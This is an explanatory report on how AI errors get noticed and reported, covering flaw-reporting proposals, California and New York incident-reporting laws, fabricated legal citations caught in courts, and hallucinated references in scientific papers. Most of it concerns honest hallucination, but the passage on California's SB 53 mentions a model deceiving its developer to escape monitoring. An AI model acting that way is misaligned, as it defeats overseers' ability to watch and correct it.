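A person who finds a reproducible fault can report it directly to the developer, as security researchers do with software. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues to improve this kind of reporting for AI. Longpre says people now either email the developer and never hear about the flaw again or shame the company on social media, and that neither ensures a fix.

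The proposal includes a standard form for reporting flaws, which would make it easier to reproduce them and decide which are urgent. It would also protect people who test models in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. A coordination center would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. Models trained on similar data can share a flaw, so a report about one company's product may help several other companies.

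Flaw reports suit a researcher who has found a clear, repeatable fault better than a user who got one strange answer. Dai and colleagues regard them as complementary to their own scheme, because programs that resolve faults one by one generally don't look for patterns across many people's experiences.

Ordinary users can now report AI incidents to some governments, but the American laws cover only extreme cases. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to provide a way for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal, which accepts confidential reports from both groups.

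The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers injuries or deaths that result from losing control of a model, or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A made-up court case clearly doesn't qualify, and a wrong drug dose that kills one person probably doesn't either.

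Under the law, Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary, but only of incidents it has reviewed, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A user's report could therefore go unread without anyone outside the office finding out. The law requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but it doesn't require them to reply.

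New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also provides for reports from "a member of the public", as quoted by IRMI. Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Dai and colleagues note in their paper on the group test that Articles 85 and 87 of the European Union's AI Act also provide for individuals to report harms.

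## Fabricated legal citations: what opponents and judges catch

A lawyer who finds an invented case in an opponent's filing can tell the judge who is already going to rule on that filing, and has a reason to, because discrediting it helps the lawyer's client. A citation names a volume and a page, so anyone with the right database can check it in a minute or two. Judges can punish the person who filed the fake, and they often describe what happened in a public decision, so researchers can count the fakes that were caught.

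Checking, recognizing, reporting and correcting should therefore all work better in court than almost anywhere else that people use AI. If many fake citations still get past opponents and judges, people probably catch an even smaller share of errors in private chatbot conversations.

*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous in 2023, but it wasn't the first case. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists an Australian appeal from six weeks earlier in which a man without a lawyer had cited authorities that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations in *Mata*, the plaintiff's two New York lawyers filed what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and made the lawyers write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

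Castel also attached one of the fake cases to his order as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two major US legal research services, which lawyers use to check citations, at first loaded the fake case's full text and added links to the cases it cited, which led to other fakes. They removed the text within days.

### How many cases courts have recorded

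Charlotin's database contained 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 for November 23.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material and discussed the use of AI more than in passing. He also includes some decisions with unconfirmed allegations of AI use, and describes including them as a judgment call. An entry may record only a warning, so 2,334 isn't the number of people courts have punished.

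The total is a minimum, because a fake appears in it only if somebody notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. If a lawyer quietly warns an opponent, who then withdraws the filing, there may be no decision to find. This may happen fairly often, since *AI Hallucinations in Court*, a guide from the legal software company Clio, says civility is almost always the right first move.

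The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the fall from the first quarter to the third may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his database's total at 712 on December 29, 2025. By October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), it had 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, so he had added more than 200 older decisions since December. That raised the count for those years by about a third, while the fall was only 19%.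 Decisions also come some time after the filings they discuss, so the counts respond slowly to changes in the models or in how carefully people check.

Even a complete list of decisions wouldn't show what share of fakes courts catch. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier US count of 955 with about 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023, and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher. Those 40 million cases contain roughly 200 million filings. Even if fakes are rare, the database is consistent with very different catch rates. If one filing in 10,000 contained a fake, there would be 20,000 such filings, and the 1,492 US decisions would amount to about 7% of them. If one in 100,000 did, there would be 2,000, and courts would have caught about three-quarters.

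Westlaw and Lexis each put a warning on any decision that discusses a suspected hallucination, which gives each service its own list. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 797 such decisions on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis, compared with 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database. The counts were fairly close for federal courts (645, 673 and about 720) but far apart for state courts (152, 216 and about 340), so all three lists may be missing a good many state decisions. Researchers could apply capture–recapture to the overlaps between the lists to estimate how many decisions are on none of them, but not how many fabricated citations nobody noticed.

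### People without lawyers

Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published Canadian decisions from January 1, 2024, to March 10, 2026, for the language judges use when they can't verify a citation. He found 111 decisions in which courts or tribunals had flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases. Seven of the decisions were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 82 of the 111, the court found or presumed that AI was responsible.

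Macintosh Zheng, who is building a tool for checking citations, also calls his data a floor. In 54 of the decisions, the court didn't identify the fake cases, so even the number of fakes that judges noticed is unknown.

People representing themselves submitted the fabricated citations in 87 of the 111 decisions (78%). By Vaquill AI's count, they account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database (59%). In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Matthew Lee, 2026) attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

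These shares don't show that people without lawyers file fakes more often, and Lee says so about his own figures. They may, since they usually have no legal training or subscription to a legal database. But judges may also read their filings more suspiciously. Lee quotes a British judge who recommended "extreme caution" with authorities cited by people representing themselves. If other judges agree, they will catch a larger share of these people's fakes than of lawyers'.

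### Who finds the fakes

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how often opponents and judges each find fake citations. Charlotin's database records the party that used AI, the kind of hallucination and the outcome, but has no column for who noticed the fake. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 US cases involving lawyers, including some where the opponent found the problem and some where the court did. Bloomberg Government says only that opponents "often" point out fakes and that judges "sometimes" discover them. A researcher could produce a rough count by reading the decisions, though some may not mention who noticed first.

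When opponents find a fake, the response can be quick. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner told Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in the United States, that one of its motions contained errors. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its filings, found errors in earlier ones too, told the court and promised a corrected motion (Barago, 2026, *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*).

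A correction can also leave the error in place. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the opposing lawyer admitted using AI and filed a new version the next day. The new version left out the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The defendants had to check the correction too and write to the court again.

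Judges who find fake citations themselves lose time they would otherwise spend on the dispute. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found that five cases cited in one motion didn't exist, and then had to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of settling a routine point of procedure. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo of Laredo, Texas, wrote that her busy court had "scant resources" for finding such errors. The only real case in the brief before her was one the opposing lawyer had supplied.

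### When opponents miss them

Three appeals show how fakes can get past opposing lawyers who have every reason to look for them.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in California in 2025, the opposing lawyers learned of the fabricated citations only after the court ordered the lawyer responsible to explain them. The court refused to award the opposing lawyers any money because they hadn't alerted it to the fabrications. A commentary on Xira infers from this that lawyers might be entitled to compensation if they spot fabricated citations and tell the court, but don't deserve any if they miss them. It adds that before generative AI, lawyers could fairly safely assume that the cases an opponent cited existed.

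In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided on June 1, 2026, roughly half the cases cited in one brief either didn't exist or were falsely attributed to that court. The judges found the errors themselves and ordered the lawyer who filed the brief to pay $5,000. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that the judges also asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. They suggested that it could have been more diligent and that pointing out the fakes would have strengthened its own brief.

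The third appeal, *Landberg v. City of New York*, began when a woman tripped on a loose brick in a sidewalk and sued the landowner and the city. While preparing for the hearing, the appeal judges found that her lawyer's brief cited at least three cases that appeared not to exist and misrepresented the law in ten others. They asked both defendants' lawyers why neither had pointed this out. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part that concerned the city. Judge Valerie Brathwaite Nelson told the lawyers that anyone who had read the brief and looked up the cases would have realized they had a responsibility to alert the court.

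The defendants in *Landberg* had won in the lower court, and the appeal judges upheld that result in June 2026. Because the defendants had already won once, their lawyers had less to gain from scrutinizing the brief than lawyers who were losing. With two defendants, each lawyer could also leave some of the reading to the other, as people do in models of free-riding.

All three episodes became public only because judges noticed what opponents had missed, so they can't show how often both miss a fake.

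### Is there a duty to check an opponent's citations?

American lawyers generally have to report another lawyer's serious misconduct if they know about it, but UIC Law Library says they have no duty to look for it. The library also sees a trend in recent rulings toward expecting parties to check each other's citations. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a federal court in Texas said it "expects all parties to assist" by pointing out citation errors, and warned that the errors might otherwise go undetected and lead to an outcome the law doesn't support.

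So far, lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations are more likely to be denied something they request than to be sanctioned. A lawyer named Wilkinson told the ABA Journal that they may avoid sanctions, but the court may refuse their request if it is "disappointed in their lack of due diligence". According to the same article, a federal court in northern Mississippi has also criticized lawyers for missing fakes, and a California appeal court imposed stricter penalties in March 2026 in a case where neither the lawyers nor the trial judge had noticed the fake citations.

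LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* argues that lawyers already have a duty to check their opponents' citations, because a competent lawyer verifies the law cited against a client. This is persuasive for the cases an argument depends on, since a lawyer can hardly answer a case without reading it, but less so for the twentieth citation supporting a point that nobody disputes. A broad duty would also shift work from the person who used AI carelessly to someone who did nothing wrong, and lawyers who know that the other side must check their citations have slightly less reason to check them themselves.

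Checking an opponent's citations is expensive. If a brief has 30 citations, each takes two minutes to look up, and the lawyer charges $400 an hour, confirming that every case exists costs $400. If one brief in 200 contains a fake, a lawyer who checks every brief spends $80,000 on average for each one found. Looking up the cases pays for itself only if the lawyer was going to read them anyway, or if exposing a fake does serious damage to the other side's case.

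Courts sometimes make the person who filed fake citations pay. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found fake citations in their filing. But by Vaquill AI's count, only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers include a payment of more than $1. The median among those is $3,000, and some of the payments are fines, which don't go to the opponent. Punishment is also inconsistent. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes another case in the Chicago appeals court, in which a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of wrong or hallucinated citations and wanted sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

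Checking a brief would usually be less work for the person who files it, who should have read the cases already. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The State Bar of California has proposed a similar rule for lawyers. Ontario already makes parties certify that their citations are authentic, but Macintosh Zheng points out that people who don't know that AI invents cases will sign in good faith.

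### When the judge relies on a fake

The last check fails when a judge accepts an invented case. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order siding with a party who had seemingly relied on fake citations. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes it as apparently the first known ruling of its kind. In May 2026 a California appeal court reversed the judgment in *H.C. v. Contreras* and sent the case back. The database entry for that case lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI.

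Judges also introduce such errors themselves. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the US Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticized two federal judges for faulty rulings that involved AI hallucinations. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that listed 1,345 incidents by April 2026, including 16 that involved judges.

Sixteen is a small number, but it may be less complete than the count for lawyers. A judge can catch a lawyer's error before ruling, while a judge's error is usually discovered only if the losing side reads the ruling closely and can afford to challenge it. If one side didn't appear or had no lawyer, there may be nobody to do that.

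Some tribunals try to avoid the problem by checking everything. In a decision Charlotin quotes, one tribunal told the parties that it looks at every case in both sides' submissions, so it would inevitably have discovered the fakes. A tribunal that really does this could produce a much better figure than a minimum count, because it would know how many citations it had checked as well as how many were fake.

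### Do newer models invent fewer cases?

Charlotin attributes the recent fall in cases to improved models, but that is only partly consistent with the best experiment on the question. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took real filings that contained hallucinations and worked out prompts that could have produced them. They gave the 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025, each once the default for free users. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match the volume and page.

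Early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% in the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, an increase too large to attribute to chance. These figures understate the problem because they exclude citations to real cases that don't support what the document says about them.

Newer models also put more citations in each document, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. If each citation independently has a 1.23% chance of being fake, the chance that a document contains at least one fake is about 12% with ten citations and about 22% with 20. If each has a 6.57% chance, the figure for ten citations is 49%. In practice fakes probably cluster, which would mean fewer affected documents with more fakes in each.

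The cases that newer models cite are also less well known. Other courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for the typical case from a GPT-4o model. An experienced lawyer may notice that a supposed landmark case is unfamiliar, but wouldn't expect to recognize an obscure one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that better models won't solve the problem by themselves. But the newest model they tested was GPT-5.1, and Charlotin's figures fell in 2026, so newer models may well have improved. People also use other tools, including products made for lawyers, which the database names in roughly 30 to 40 US entries.

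The errors that remain may be harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. An opponent can't find these by confirming that a case exists. If AI tools now invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the number of recorded errors could fall even if the total stayed the same.

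### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements, most of them wrong, that language models had written about real cases. The best-known system they tested was an agent based on GPT-5, which could search CourtListener and the web and read court opinions in up to 30 steps. They also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's Claude Code.

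| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent cases found | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched names and citations found | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotations found | 95% | 72% |
| Misdescribed cases found | 83% | 66% |
| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

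F1 combines the two rates above it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Code has the higher F1 because far more of its flags were right, although it missed over a third of the errors. A lawyer about to file a brief might still prefer GPT-5, accepting its false alarms to find more errors. A lawyer about to accuse an opponent would want Claude Code's precision, but should still look up every flagged case.

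Search tools made a large difference. Without them, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. But searching CourtListener, a free database, also causes false alarms, because its lookups miss some real citations. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. A person without a Westlaw subscription could easily make the same mistake and accuse an opponent of inventing a real case.

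False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary briefs. About a quarter of the citations in the full set of excerpts contained an error. If only ten of 1,000 citations were wrong, and each system flagged correct material as often as it did in the test, Claude Code would find about six of the ten errors and raise about 60 false alarms, while GPT-5 would find about eight and raise about 400. These are rough estimates, because the researchers counted flagged passages, which don't correspond exactly to citations.

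The perfect scores for nonexistent cases may also overstate performance in practice. The researchers made up those citations using the names of law reports that don't exist, whereas a chatbot often invents a case in a real series, with a believable volume and page. The excerpts were short, typically with two citations each, and GPT-5 still ran out of steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

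Even so, GPT-5 found more than ten human errors in the briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for the well-known case *Plyler v. Doe*. Most were harmless, but they had remained in briefs filed with some of the country's highest courts.

Tools that only check whether a case exists are much simpler to build, and some are free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes several from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. Liu and colleagues want wider free access to court decisions, particularly for people without lawyers. They point to Canada, where a free national database has nearly every decision since 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that verifying a case there takes only "a simple search." People still filed the fake citations described in Macintosh Zheng's 111 decisions, and most of them had no lawyer to tell them they needed to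 check.

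## AI errors in scientific papers: what volunteers and audits find

Lists of court decisions contain only the fake citations that somebody noticed. For scientific papers, researchers have also estimated the total number of fake citations, because a program can look up millions of references in public databases.

Scientific papers are less protected against errors than legal briefs because no opposing side reads them hoping to discredit them. An editor and a few peer reviewers (other researchers in the field) usually read a paper before a journal publishes it, but they may not have time to look up the references. After that, outside readers have to find any remaining errors, and a small number of volunteers do this as a serious hobby.

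### How volunteers find suspicious papers

The easiest sign of AI text to search for is a chatbot phrase that an author pasted into a paper without reading it, such as a remark about being a language model. Alex Glynn's Academ-AI is a public collection of papers that appear to contain undeclared AI text.

The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac automated this kind of search with the Problematic Paper Screener, which scans 130 million publications every week, according to an article of the same name by Cabanac and his colleague Cyril Labbé. One detector looks for leftover ChatGPT text, and another looks for "tortured phrases", the clumsy synonyms that appear when someone rewords copied text to fool plagiarism software. Retraction Watch, a news site about corrections and retractions in science, cites a paper that discussed "shrewd homes" instead of smart homes. The list of suspect phrases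 has grown from 550 in an early CNRS News report to more than 7,000, according to *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues.

Tortured phrases are older than chatbots, so they are a sign of carelessness or fraud more than of AI. The Problematic Paper Screener sets a high threshold for flagging them. Its *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page lists a paper only if it has at least five such phrases or one obvious one, like "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise", which leaves out 97% of the papers with at least one suspect phrase. People then read the listed papers to decide which are really bad. Cabanac and Labbé say the screener has been instrumental in more than 1,000 retractions, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley among the publishers that use it.

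Volunteers also look for references that don't exist. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a Nature feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), describes how Michał Wójcik, who had just finished a PhD in neuroscience, wrote programs to find references whose details don't match. He checked the results by hand and reported more than 500 papers. A reader who commented on a Retraction Watch article used a cruder method and found over 300 suspicious papers by searching for references that listed both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors.

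The usual place to report such a paper is PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published research, anonymously if they like. PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions* tells users to stick to facts, logic and publicly verifiable information, and says that authors receive alerts about comments. Many volunteers also write to the journal, since only the journal can correct or retract the paper.

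Other people find fake references by accident. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, told Retraction Watch that a colleague asked her for help finding two references from an article about mental health after bowel surgery. She looked in the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. She then searched for the rest of the list, and 12 of the 14 references didn't exist.

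The author said she had used AI while drafting and had submitted the wrong version. She sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 sources, four of which it could verify, and then a third list of 25 that all seemed real. She said the article's claims would stay the same. Waite was surprised that reviewers had missed so many fakes, though she could see how "one or two may slip through the net".

### When a fake reference names a real person

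Chatbots often attribute invented papers to real researchers, who may find out because Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, notifies researchers when somebody cites them. Few other AI errors trigger such an alert. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Cabanac, who studies fake papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. He didn't recognize the reference. Its title resembled that of a 2021 preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), but it gave the wrong journal and a broken link. Cabanac reported it on PubPeer in January and the dental journal corrected it in March, which is quick for scientific publishing. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the team had checked ChatGPT's suggestions, and that this one had slipped in during drafting.

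A citation alert for a nonexistent paper reaches the person best able to spot the error, its supposed author, who knows immediately that they never wrote it. A peer reviewer who doesn't recognize the paper has to search for it. Alerts can also expose entire fake articles. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist, opened a publication that had cited her and found a reworded copy of her preprint under six invented names, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page. The publication turned out to be part of a network of fake articles.

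Citation alerts don't always expose hallucinated references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues found that the authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than other cited authors to match any real researcher's profile. Those who did match had published 68.8% more papers than authors named in comparable real references. People with that many publications probably get a lot of alerts and read few of them closely. Sometimes an editor has to tell the researcher instead. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* told the feminist scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation of her work.

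### How many fake references there are

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked for each title in two large catalogs, allowing for small differences in spelling, and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works and cleaned up garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for those.

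A reference that still has no match may be fake, but it may also be an obscure book or a badly typed title. The share of unmatched references had stayed fairly level until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so the researchers counted only the rise since then:

hallucinated references = (share unmatched now − share unmatched before) × number of references

If the share of references with no match has risen from 1% to 1.3%, then a million references include an estimated 3,000 hallucinations, but nobody can tell which of the 13,000 unmatched references are hallucinated.

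| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The main estimate is 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a random tenth of recent papers and scaled up the count.

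Part of the rise could have another cause, such as people citing more works that the catalogs don't cover. But papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated references, which fits the researchers' explanation. The estimate may also be too low, because the method misses fake references that combine a real title with invented details. It also accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so a fake that other authors have copied can pass.

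A more basic drawback is that the method estimates the number of fakes without listing them, so nobody can check which ones readers have reported.

Most of the increase came from papers with a few unmatched references rather than many, which makes them harder to find by reading. When 12 of a paper's 14 references are fake, a reader who starts checking will easily notice. But a reader who looks up five references from a list of 50 that contains one fake has a 10% chance of finding it.

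#### A list of actual fakes

Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, took up the subject after an AI tool put a fake reference into a commentary he was polishing. The journal's editor caught it. Topaz told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he knew about hallucinations and had therefore checked the references, but still missed the fake one.

*Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter to The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, checked 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central for individual fabricated references. The researchers took the 97.1 million references with a PubMed number, which identifies a paper in the main biomedical index, and compared the title in each reference with the title listed under that number. They used software and a language model to rule out mismatches caused by formatting problems or loosely abbreviated titles. They then searched four databases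 for the remaining references and counted a reference as fabricated if it was in none of them.

An analysis published as a letter found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives the total as 4,406, but it seems to have swapped two digits. Both the letter and a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the co-authors works, give 4,046.

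One paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers examined a sample of 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged aren't fabricated. The researchers did not measure its recall, the share of all fabricated references that it catches.

The audit probably misses most fabricated references. In late 2025 it found about 51 per 10,000 papers, or roughly one in 7,700 references, given an average of 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of one in 370 for the same collection in August 2025, about twenty times as high.

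The PubMed numbers may explain most of this gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no number, so a fake reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number. The reader who searched for "J. Doe" argued that publishers' software often attaches these numbers by loose matching, and that the most blatant fakes are in the 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues left out. Still, both studies found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, and two such different methods are unlikely to agree on that by accident.

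#### Audits of other journals and conferences

Naddaf and Quill report a third kind of audit, in which Nature's news team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking software, on a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers in 2025. The software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Sixty-five had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 were fine, and 13 were unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the year's 7 million or so scholarly publications have such a reference. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the less suspicious papers by hand.

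Audits have often focused on computing conferences, perhaps because computer scientists like to build the tools. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined papers accepted at computational linguistics conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education. For *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem built a program called RefChecker and ran it on papers from four leading machine learning and security conferences. It found likely fake references even in award-winning papers.

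| Audit | Papers examined | Share with a suspected fake reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.2% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | One computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5% with two or more |

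These rates aren't directly comparable. Russinovich and colleagues, for example, also count a real title with a substantially wrong list of authors. But the difference between fields is probably real, since Zhao and colleagues also found high rates in computer science.

### How many fakes reviewers stop

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. In the 30,981 rejected manuscripts they had access to, 2.2% of references were hallucinated by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The other 21.2% of nonexistent references are kept out, but that doesn't mean moderators recognize them as fake, because moderators don't systematically check references. They reject weak papers for other reasons, and weak papers tend to have more fake references.

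The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked the versions later published in journals. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The sample includes only preprints that a journal published, so the figure doesn't count cases where an editor spotted a fake reference and rejected the paper, and no other journal took it.

Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. Grounded AI's chief executive said that its software flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch a large share. He sells the software, though, and some of those submissions would have been rejected anyway. The two findings are compatible if editors mostly catch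 fakes by rejecting whole papers and rarely fix individual references in the papers they accept. A rejected author can also submit the paper to another journal with the same references.

### What happens after publication

When Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, publishers had acted on about 45 of the 2,810 papers and taken no action on the other 98.4%.

Readers may have noticed more than 1.6% of the affected papers. Someone may spot a fake reference and tell nobody, or post about it on PubPeer without the journal responding, or the journal may still be investigating. The problem was growing so fast that many of the papers were only months old, and journals are slow. PubPeer's own figures, reported by Retraction Watch, show a median of ten months between the first comment on a paper and its retraction. Looking up all 2,810 papers on PubPeer would give a much better estimate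 of how many somebody had caught, though it would miss problems reported only by private email.

Readers' comments seem to matter in retractions. Of the 59,843 papers retracted since PubPeer launched in 2012, 20,784 (35%) already had comments on the site. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), Dorothy Bishop looked at 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. She expected 10–20% to have earlier comments, but 58% did. The higher figure makes sense because widely read papers are more likely to meet a skeptical reader. Neither figure proves that the comments caused the retractions, and both cover every kind of problem, not only AI errors.

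Most comments don't lead to any visible action. *How do journals deal with problematic articles* (2023), by José Luis Ortega and Lorena Delgado-Quirós, classified 17,244 papers that people had commented on. Journals had issued notices for 21.5% of the papers that the researchers thought deserved one. Pesquisa FAPESP points out that some complaints may have been unfounded, and that journals don't announce when they investigate a complaint and drop it.

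A fake reference can stay in a published article even after it has been widely publicized. In November 2025 a Springer Nature journal published an article that criticized PubPeer as open to misuse. PubPeer users found that five of its references didn't seem to exist. The article also cited a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had still not updated the article.

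### The limits of volunteer work

A few people do much of this work. The ten most active commenters Bishop could identify had made the first comment on 27% of the 800 papers. If several of them lost interest, the number of catches could fall sharply without the papers getting any better.

Volunteers have little financial reason to keep checking papers. Nobody pays them for finding a made-up reference. Sholto David received $2.6 million after suing an American cancer institute over fraudulent research, according to For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts* (2025), but that was a whistleblower reward for exposing misuse of public money. Volunteers may also face threats. *Schneider Shorts* (2024) reports that the editor of an ophthalmology journal accused a volunteer of slander and warned of "repercussions". One case doesn't show how common such threats are, but it helps explain why many people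 on PubPeer use pseudonyms.

Journals and universities have limits too. *The PubPeer conundrum* (2024) argues that the number of comments has overwhelmed American research institutions, partly because the institutions treat every comment about data as a possible misconduct allegation.

A dispute over British education journals shows how hard it can be to tell correct alarms from false ones. Stephen Vainker, a school teacher with a PhD, flagged more than 100 papers in journals of the British Educational Research Association (BERA). He relied heavily on about 100 stock phrases that had been rare before 2023. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘AI slop’ in education research ‘or lose teacher trust’* reports that BERA looked into the papers and decided most needed no further action.

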